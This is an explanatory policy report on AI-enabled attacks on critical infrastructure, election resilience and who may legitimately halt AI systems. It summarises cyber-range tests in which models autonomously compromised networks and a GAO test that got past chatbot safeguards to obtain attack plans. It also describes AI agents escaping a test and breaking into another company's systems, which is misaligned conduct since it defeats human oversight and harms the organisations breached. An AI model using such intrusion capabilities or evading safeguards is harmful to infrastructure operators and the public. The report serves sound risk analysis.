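# AI-enabled infrastructure disruption, democracy and control of the off-switch

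## Critical infrastructure, legitimate authority and the meanings of an off-switch

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, the economy or government, such as power, water, communications, health care and payments. Elections, courts and ministries depend on these systems, so anyone who can switch off this infrastructure holds political power, even if nobody meant to grant it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help an attacker cause an outage. Also, as hospitals, banks and utilities build AI into their work, switching off the AI becomes more like switching off the service. An off-switch here means the technical ability to halt a system together with the authority to do it.

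The definition that American agencies cite most often dates from October 2001. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, infrastructure is critical if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The same section lists "continuity of government" among its aims, which is narrower than protecting democracy because a government can stay in office even when an election fails.

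Early attempts to turn the definition into a list went badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts how a federal database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Inconsistent reporting by the states was part of the problem. A list of assets also leaves out how they depend on each other, and policy has since shifted somewhat towards identifying which functions have to keep running. The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of it.

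### How one failure becomes several

The electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting technical factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. According to press reports gathered in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*, it affected nearly all of the peninsula, which has a population of almost 60 million.

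Mobile masts failed next, because without mains power a mast runs on batteries or a generator, if it has either. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from the measurement company Ookla to track the loss of service in Portugal as these reserves ran down. Before the blackout, fewer than one user in a thousand had no service. Within two hours it was more than one in ten, and by the evening more than one in three. The power cut had also shut down home Wi-Fi, which pushed extra traffic onto the masts that still worked. At the worst point, about 16% of customers of the operator MEO had no service, compared with more than 90% at its rival DIGI. Kehoe attributes much of that gap to differences in backup power.

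Payments depended on both the electricity and the phone network. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compared the day with a similar Monday three weeks earlier and found that card transactions fell by about 55%, and at small shops by more than 80% at the worst moments. Most card terminals had enough battery, and the central systems that clear and settle payments kept working. But shops had no working computers or weighing scales, fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and customers could not reach the banks' apps, which were still running at head office. In many areas, connections came back only about two hours after the electricity did. Large shops with generators lost less trade, helped by chip cards that can approve a purchase without a network, and some served customers from shops that had closed.

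The blackout did not fall on an election day, so the evidence for the last link, the polling place, comes from the United States. Many American polling places check voters in on electronic poll books, which supplement or replace the printed list of voters. The federal Election Assistance Commission reports that a growing number of jurisdictions use them (EAC, 2023). Verified Voting's *Electronic Poll Book Use in the United States* (2020) pointed out that many of these devices need a network connection. A power cut or a network failure can therefore disable them. Smaller faults can also disrupt check-in. Votebeat (2024) reported that in Michigan in 2024, a server overloaded by other applications severely slowed check-in on the first morning of early voting. StateScoop reported delays and long lines in San Bernardino County, California, after Wi-Fi trouble kept poll books from synchronising.

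None of these failures stopped an election. Government Technology reports that when poll books malfunctioned in Franklin County, Ohio, officials switched to paper at 5:30 in the morning, and that Upshur County, Texas, kept its polls open later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends sending a paper copy of the poll book to each polling place. The California Code of Regulations requires poll books to keep recording voters while the network is down, and under the Connecticut Administrative Code's *Loss of power at the polling location*, the official in charge finds flashlights so that voting can continue. The EAC's *6 Tips for Contingency and Disaster Planning* advises officials to write to the power company asking it to postpone planned repairs. A power failure on its own would probably slow an American election day rather than halt it, at least where officials have printed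 the list of voters.

Throughout the chain, a failure in one system spreads to the next if the next depends on it and has no independent substitute. A backup such as a charged battery or a printed list stops the failure, or at least weakens it.

### Computers that move things, and models that act

Office computers store and pass on information, such as email, bills and voter lists. Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard American guidance, defines it as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An intruder who reaches a water company's operational technology can change the water that comes out of customers' taps, whereas one in its office network can steal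 or scramble its records.

Cutting power to an office computer loses some work at worst, but suddenly halting a chemical plant can cause the very release its operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses such plants in *The Law of Stop* to show that "off" is not always the safe state.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, store what it has learned. Running the trained model on new input is called inference. Computers combine the input with the weights in a very long series of calculations to produce an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A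 frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

Who can stop an AI model depends largely on where it runs. Most customers of a frontier developer never receive the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can refuse those requests. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, so copies run on other people's machines and the developer cannot switch them all off.

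An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces text, from the ordinary program that carries out its requests. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request and the program, which holds the password to the account, sends the email. A person can therefore halt the agent without interfering with the model, by cancelling the password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

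This works only for someone who controls the program and knows what it is doing. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some writers reserve the term for more serious cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of the International AI Safety Report 2026, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes incidents that people detect and end at modest cost.

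### Two off-switches under one name

Public debate uses "off-switch" for two different powers. One is the power to turn off services that society needs, for example by attacking a grid or cutting a region's internet, and the fear is that this will be too easy. The other is the power to halt a dangerous AI system, and the fear is that nobody will manage to use it in time. As long as the services and the AI are separate, a country can sensibly make the first power very hard to use and the second quick and certain.

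Suppose a network of twelve hospitals runs on one company's model. Agents built on it read scans, draft prescriptions and assign beds, and the hospitals have let go most of the staff who used to do this work. A researcher then shows that a line of hidden text in a referral letter can make the agents change a patient's dose, which is a good reason to halt them. Because the model runs on the company's servers, the company can do so within minutes by refusing the hospitals' requests, but the hospitals would immediately lose their prescribing and bed management. A saboteur could cripple the hospitals through the same control panel, and a patient waiting in an ambulance would find it hard to tell the two shutdowns apart.

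The merger gives the company leverage over the hospitals, and over any government responsible for them, even if it never threatens anyone. It also makes the dangerous model harder to stop, because the hospital directors will reasonably ask to keep it on until they have a replacement. A stop can also spread wider than intended. In June 2026, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

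How far the two powers merge depends on what the hospitals can fall back on. Spanish hospitals kept running on generators during the blackout, according to an El País report collected by Carbon Brief. A generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, and staff can test it in advance. A second company's model might serve the same purpose, but only if the hospitals have already connected it and checked it on their own cases, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Hospitals could also go back to working by hand if they still had enough trained staff, but the twelve in the example do not.

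### Who can, who may and who ought to

Arguments about who controls an off-switch can easily confuse capability, legal authority and legitimacy. Capability is the practical means to operate the switch, such as passwords, machines or physical access. The holder of an off-switch is whoever can operate it, whether or not they are entitled to. Legal authority is permission under the law to operate it. Legitimacy concerns who ought to have the power, and in a democracy it rests on more than legal permission. A legitimate public authority holds its power under law and within limits, courts can review what it does, and citizens or their representatives can remove or overrule it.

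An engineer at the company that serves the twelve hospitals has the access to stop the model tonight. Her legal authority is private. It comes from her employer and the contract with the hospitals, and it gives her no power to bind anyone else. If she cuts the agents off because she sees them changing doses, few people would call that an abuse, even if she skipped an approval. If she cuts them off because the regional government has criticised her employer, almost everyone would call it an abuse. She has the same access and types the same commands in both cases, so her ability to stop the model cannot be what justifies stopping it.

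A minister who telephones the company and demands that it withdraw the model is in nearly the reverse position. No statute gives him the power to require this, and he has no access to the servers. The company may well comply anyway, because it wants government contracts and would rather not make an enemy, and he is then a holder in practice. Unlike the engineer, he can say that voters put his government in office, but election to an office brings only the powers of that office. A demand by telephone may also leave no written grounds, no time limit and no order that the company or the hospitals could readily challenge in court.

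The best argument for the minister is urgency. If patients are dying, waiting for parliament to pass a law looks absurd, and some people would defend him on moral grounds while conceding that he broke the law. The usual answer is emergency powers, which are exceptional powers that a government may use for a limited time in a crisis. If the legislature has written them in advance, the minister can act the same day and still answer for it afterwards. These powers are also dangerous, because the person who declares the emergency is often the one who gains them. A statute also does not guarantee that an order is legitimate. A governing majority could pass a law that let the minister cut off hospitals in districts that voted against him, and his order would be an abuse even though a statute allowed it.

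The third case is a health regulator. A statute empowers it to suspend an unsafe medical system on stated grounds, and the company can challenge the decision before a judge. The regulator issues a stop order, a binding instruction from a public authority to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. Of the three, the regulator has the strongest claim to decide, but it may be the least able to act because it needs the company to obey. If the hospitals were running an open-weight model on their own machines, an order to the developer would have no effect. Even with judicial review, the regulator can misjudge the evidence and close a service that was saving lives, and a court may take weeks to correct the mistake.

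### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides the difference between a switch, which is a device, and stopping, which is an institutional practice. His plainest example is an escalator accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the foot of the escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders went past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed and had permission to use. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

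For any stop, Perez asks what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging it. On an escalator, anyone present may stop the whole machine when there is a visible danger, and common sense is enough to judge that. In the hospital example, all four answers are open to dispute. The company could halt the model for all its customers, close only the hospitals' account, or remove the agents' permission to write prescriptions while leaving bed management running. The company, the hospitals or the regulator could have the power to choose among these options, and the law would have to provide for disagreements between them. One successful trick in a researcher's test might be enough evidence, or it might take a patient receiving the wrong dose. The developer knows the model best, the researcher knows the flaw, and the doctors know what happens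 on a ward when the system stops.

Perez also looked for missing answers in some 1,400 reported cases of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified the cases independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, somebody usually had the means to intervene but no clear authority to use them. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80% figure may well be too high, because a database of reported harms tends to miss systems that someone halted early and quietly. The split between missing authority and missing capability is less affected by this bias, but it depends on the two models' judgement of what could have been done.

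The first two questions cover capability and legal authority, and the other two cover evidence, which a bare list of powers leaves out. Perez addresses legitimacy only in part, by asking how people can contest a stop. An authoritarian government could answer all four questions precisely, naming the official, the threshold and the approved experts, and still use the switch against its opponents.

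## What AI adds to attacks on power, water and communications

An AI-enabled disruption is an outage that AI made possible, made cheaper or faster to cause, or made wider. Whether an outage qualifies depends on what the same attackers would have managed without AI. If a gang locks a hospital's computers and then asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note, the outage would have happened anyway. AI may have made the difference if a model explained pumps to a gang in which nobody understood them. Outsiders can seldom check directly whether AI made a difference, so most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do and from files that attackers left behind.

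### Three outages without AI

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours, largely by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, had spent months inside the companies' networks. In December 2016 the same group attacked a transmission substation outside Kyiv with software that could operate the breakers by itself. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour. Judging by the lost load, the outage probably affected several hundred thousand of the city's almost three million people.

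The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group encrypted part of the company's office network. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, writes in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the attack affected accounting and billing. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Colonial's fuel normally reaches some 50 million people, but there is no good count of how many went short. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

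The criminals caused the longest stoppage of the three without interfering with any pumps. The Russian officers needed far more skill and preparation to cut the power for an evening.

All three are tiny beside the attacks that worry AI policy researchers. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* asks what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage, and estimates a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, puts this four orders of magnitude above any grid cyberattack on record. The Ukrainian figures roughly agree. If all 225,000 customers had been without power for six hours, that would be about 1.4 million customer-hours, while 100 million people for a week is nearly 17 billion person-hours, some 12,000 times as many. (A customer is usually a household, so the ratio in people would be somewhat lower.)

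### From the office network to the circuit breaker

In an attack like the Ukrainian ones, the intruder first gets into an office network, explores it and gains administrator privileges. The intruder then crosses into operational technology, which careful utilities keep separate from the office network. There, the intruder has to understand the equipment well enough to make it do harm, and get past protective devices meant to prevent that harm. The outage then has to last despite repair crews' efforts to end it. Colonial's attackers did not need to go beyond the office network, because the company itself shut down the pipeline.

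AI has helped attackers explore networks and gain administrator access, both in tests and in real intrusions. Public evidence on whether it helps them cross from those networks into industrial control systems is limited to a few successes in simulation and one failure at a real water company. There is almost no evidence that AI has helped anyone damage equipment or prolong an outage.

The best tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding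 in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range centred on operational technology, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result doesn't show how well it can attack industrial equipment.

A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The three successful Cooling Tower runs are the strongest public evidence that a model can reach industrial controls unaided, but that evidence is still limited. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also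 had ten attempts at each network, which an intruder at a real waterworks may not get.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The tasks cover separate skills such as finding flaws in a program, and only six of them take a human eight hours or more. The newest models solve nearly all of those six, so AISI can no longer measure these models well with this set of tasks.

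### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to solve. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to take over the Windows computers in the research division. The range has strong security settings and automatic protection on its machines, and unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker to find.

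Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The "five hours" in several headlines was the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

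Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and no security staff watched the network. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well with their simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, though they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity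 test* (2026).

The more important limit for infrastructure is that Zero Energy ends when the model controls office-type computers. It greatly strengthens the evidence that AI can explore a network and gain an administrator's powers, but it adds no evidence about attacks on pumps or breakers. Cooling Tower remains the relevant test for those. Control of the office network might be enough, however, for an attacker to cause a Colonial-style shutdown.

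### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the technical work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decisions per target. The group broke into a small number of the organisations. Claude sometimes hindered the group by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it has a commercial interest in its model looking both powerful and well supervised. The group was spying and did not disrupt any services, but the case is relevant to infrastructure attacks because espionage and sabotage have the same early stages.

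An intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, came closer to physical equipment. An unknown attacker broke into its office network in January 2026, during a campaign that hit nine Mexican government bodies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The security company Gambit later recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, analysed more than 350 of them in *AI in the Breach*. The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems, Claude identified a server linking the office to industrial equipment as important and recommended it as a target. Claude then tried to guess the server's password and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

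AI made this attack faster. Claude wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line program, and did in hours what Dragos says would normally take days or weeks. But the techniques were already public, and Dragos concluded that current models add no new capability specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that prevention alone is no longer enough. Its conclusion about current models is easier to believe because it doesn't help Dragos's sales.

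More attacks on office networks followed. *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, describes an FBI alert of 13 November about attackers who use ARTEX, an AI-driven program that automates the stages of a break-in. Their targets include energy and telecommunications companies. The FBI says the attackers can gain privileged access less than three hours after their first attack.

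The closest case to an AI-enabled disruption of a public service happened in Britain. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions in passing that some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after an "AI-powered hack". The Jakarta Post lists an unnamed UK department, the Canadian government and the European Commission as recent victims of AI-assisted attacks. Neither article explains what the AI contributed, so it is unclear whether the outage would have happened without it. The attacks also involved government computers, not industrial equipment. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 in which AI helped an attacker stop a pump, open a breaker or otherwise interfere with operational technology.

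### The November 2026 outages

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of failures hit American banks, airlines and government agencies, and many people suspected an AI attack. The known evidence does not implicate AI as an attacker in any of the failures.

JPMorgan Chase blamed the slow transactions of 16 November on a software bug in its hardware systems. Customers could still reach their accounts and money, according to IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026), and other banks reported delays in transactions that involved Chase. Microsoft traced the loss of email and other services to a software defect. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded departing flights nationwide for more than four hours after excess data traffic overwhelmed old telecommunications equipment. The agency was investigating two sites as possible sources, one of which had just received a new router.

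The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, lost part of its classified internal network on 17 November. The agency described this as a temporary degradation during scheduled maintenance and, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*, said that critical functions kept working. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said staff had installed a patch for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and some systems did not restart afterwards. AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws, which prompted agencies and companies to patch. AI therefore contributed to the outage at most indirectly, through a defensive repair.

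Not everyone accepted the official account. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who found the coincidence hard to believe. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, mentions the bank and NSA outages just before declaring that an "AI emergency" has arrived, though she does not say that AI caused them. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a government might not want to admit an attack, and officials said there was "no evidence" of one before the investigations had finished. But separate organisations each gave a different, specific cause, and several of these causes reflect badly on them. According to IBTimes Australia's *NSA's Highly Classified Internal Network Goes Down*, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed new technology running on very old computers and expected more such failures.

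### States, criminals and terrorists

Actors who might want an outage differ in what they can do and what restrains them. The table shows the usual pattern, but every row has exceptions.

| Actor | Access | Skill | Motive | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Hidden access to some networks already; their own models or the best available | High, including staff who know industrial equipment | Espionage, leverage, preparation for war | Fear of retaliation and escalation |
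| Criminals | Stolen or purchased passwords; commercial and open-weight models | Good on office networks, usually weak on industrial equipment | Money | Attention from police and governments |
| Terrorists | Public information; physical approach to sites | Usually low in hacking | Casualties, fear, economic harm | Little except the risk of capture |

States can already do much of what people fear from AI. In February 2024, American agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers took little of value to a spy, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denies this. If the agencies are right, China could hold an off-switch for some American services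 despite having no legal authority over them. Such access gives a government leverage in a dispute once the other side learns of it, even before it is used.

AI could help a state find and keep such access in many more places. GovAI doubts this would much change the risk of a catastrophic attack in peacetime, because the strongest states may already be able to launch one and refrain for fear of retaliation. That argument depends on deterrence continuing to work, and it is weakest in a war, when retaliation has already begun. It also applies less to weaker states that have so far lacked that ability. The strongest states will use the new models too. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Axios reporter Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command intends to deploy the strongest models it can get, even Chinese ones.

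For criminals, AI mainly makes the work they already do cheaper. They don't need to understand the machinery if locking the billing system is enough to make a company shut down its pipeline, and a model that breaks into office networks cheaply lets them attack more companies. They do show some restraint, but it is unreliable. The Colonial Pipeline attackers said they wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society, but by then drivers were already queuing for petrol.

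Terrorists have the motive to cause the worst harm but usually have the least skill, so AI could in principle make the most difference to them. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether chatbots would help plan attacks. It randomly assigned two of four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO released its report on 18 November without revealing its prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

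The grid plans were for physical attacks on substations, not hacking. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one used a drone and the other firearms, while FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes both as drone attacks. According to FedScoop, experts the GAO consulted thought the grid attacks would have had an effect. The GAO called the plans largely viable, although its site visits found that a map had misplaced roads and that high walls would have hidden the targets.

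The test shows that a determined person could get past the safeguards of early 2026, but not that the chatbots gave that person an advantage. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the investigators had learned anything that an ordinary web search would not have told them, and the GAO replied that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. The investigators also filled gaps with outside sources and their own experience, which a lone amateur would lack. They ran only one trial per chatbot, so the results have no statistical weight. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

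Physical attacks on substations are not new and do not require AI. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for four days. The outage lasted far longer than either Ukrainian blackout, though it affected fewer people. Since such attacks are possible without AI, a lack of information is probably not the main reason they have been rare.

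### Whether AI favours the attacker

The argument that AI adds to the threat starts from a long-standing advantage for attackers: they need only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them. AI makes it easier to search for that way in, and attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders are slower. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but few utilities can do this with industrial equipment because they have to test a patch first and often wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

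The developers have responded mainly by giving defenders the strongest models first, but that head start has been short. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by early May *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. Franco claims, without citing a test, that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with similar abilities. If he is right, no developer could cut off an attacker who used such a model.

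Defenders also have advantages, the oldest of which are physical. A pressure relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a hacked computer cannot keep it shut. Protective relays disconnect a generator before it destroys itself. Such devices greatly limit what an intruder can do by taking over the operators' screens, but many safety systems are now digital. In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which prevented an accident but caused an outage.

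Manual operation shortens outages more than it prevents them. It is the main reason the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 lasted hours and not days. Franco suggests that Colonial may not have planned properly for shutting down and restarting its pipeline by hand. Like the hospitals that had let most of their staff go, a utility loses this protection if it no longer employs people who know the manual procedures and can reach the sites.

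AI also helps defenders. In March 2026, AISI and the NCSC recommended using it to scan for weak settings, test whether a flaw is exploitable and map the paths an intruder could take (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Defenders can do this with full knowledge of the network, which attackers lack. In June, President Trump ordered the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws and decide which to fix first. Someone still has to install the fixes, though, and the NSA's experience in November shows that installing one can bring systems down.

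Fast detection may matter more than perfect patching. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent a team of friendly hackers against two infrastructure organisations, one of them isolated all three compromised machines within 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. A response that fast would come well before a model that needs 15 hours had finished, and well within even the three hours in the FBI's alert. But when CISA's team resumed from an assumed position inside the network, it still found routes to privileged systems. Many small utilities also have nobody watching at night, so they are much more like the undefended networks on which AISI's models first succeeded than like the organisation that responded within 20 minutes.

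The balance has therefore probably shifted towards attackers on poorly monitored office networks. Nobody has shown the same shift for long physical outages, and official assessments have offered little help in judging the risk. In December 2024 the GAO examined 17 government assessments of AI risks to infrastructure, and FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* reports that none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be.

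GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack on the American grid that causes $100 billion in damage. Attackers seem to lack the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and attacks causing $10 billion in damage look much easier. AI agents might supply some of that labour. At the median cost of a Zero Energy run, attacking a hundred networks would cost less than $17,000, so money would hardly be an obstacle. But each utility would have its own arrangement of equipment. The attackers would have to strike many utilities at nearly the same time, before the first blackout alerted the rest, and then keep the power off while crews went out to close the breakers by hand. AISI's ranges each have one network and one goal, so they do not test whether agents could do that.

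## When the loss of services becomes a threat to democracy

A blackout can spoil food, strand travellers and kill people without changing how a country is governed. Portugal held its parliamentary election on schedule three weeks after the blackout of April 2025. For an outage to threaten democracy, it must stop a democratic function such as an election, lower people's trust in government, or prompt the government to take emergency powers. The damage must then outlast the outage, and the courts, legislatures and election officials who would normally repair it must fail to do so. AI affects this risk mainly by making outages more frequent or widespread.

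### Four stages of an election

An election depends on working services when people register, when they vote, when officials count the ballots and when they publish the result.

Voter registration is most vulnerable to an outage at its deadline. On 13 October 2020, the last day to register in Virginia, a roadside crew accidentally cut a fibre-optic cable and took the state's registration website offline for several hours. A federal judge extended the deadline by about two days. A month earlier, the same accident would have done little more than make voters wait to register.

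Polling leaves less room for delay because so much of it happens on one day, in thousands of places. Judges and election boards can extend voting hours. The Hill's *Here's where voting hours were extended on Tuesday* reports that in 2022 a judge kept all 782 polling places in Harris County, Texas, open for an extra hour after some had allegedly opened late. Another judge gave voters in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two more hours after a paper shortage. But an extension can itself cause a dispute between parties. According to CNN's *Poll Hours Extended In Some Areas* (2018), an Indiana judge extended voting at 12 precincts at the request of the county's Democrats, and the state's Republicans planned to challenge the decision. They argued that votes cast after 6 p.m. had to be provisional, meaning set aside until officials check them.

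Counting can wait if voters have marked paper ballots. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) point out in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* that machines count more than 95% of American ballots. If the machines fail, poll workers can lock paper ballots away and count them later, as they did in part of Wake County, North Carolina, in 2018, when humid air stopped the machines from accepting ballots. If a voting machine that keeps no paper record loses votes, nobody can recount them.

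The published result is probably the easiest part of an election to fake and to correct. Before Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, hackers broke into the central election commission's computers and planted a false result showing a far-right candidate had won. Staff removed it shortly before the commission was due to publish, but Russian state television broadcast the false figures. The real result came from paper ballots, which the hackers could not reach.

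On 11 September 2001, polls for New York's primaries, including the contest for mayor, had been open for less than three hours when the first plane hit the World Trade Center. A judge halted voting in the city, Governor George Pataki suspended the primary across the state, and the legislature moved it to 25 September. Votes cast on machines in the city that morning did not count. The outgoing mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, asked to stay for three extra months to manage the recovery, but the legislature did not change the law to let him. The general election took place in November as planned, and his successor took office on 1 January.

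The attack delayed an election by two weeks and may have changed who voted in it, but nobody stayed in office longer because of it. It helped that the legislature quickly set a new date and that Pataki was not on the ballot. A presidential election is harder to postpone. Federal law sets the day, and no president can move it. Since 2022, a state may extend voting for president after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only under rules it enacted before election day.

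### How many votes an outage could cost

Suppose a candidate is on course to win a state by 20,000 votes. An outage then hits a city where officials expect 400,000 people to vote, 65% of them for her and 35% for her opponent. For every 100 of them who stay home, she loses 65 votes and her opponent loses 35, so her lead shrinks by 30. The outage would have to keep about 66,700 people (20,000 / 0.30) from voting to erase her lead, or one in six of the city's expected voters.

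The result depends heavily on the margin and on how lopsided the city is.

| Statewide margin | Split in the affected city | Voters who must stay away | Share of the 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 to 20 | 33,333 | 8.3% |
| 20,000 | 65 to 35 | 66,667 | 16.7% |
| 20,000 | 55 to 45 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 65 to 35 | 6,667 | 1.7% |

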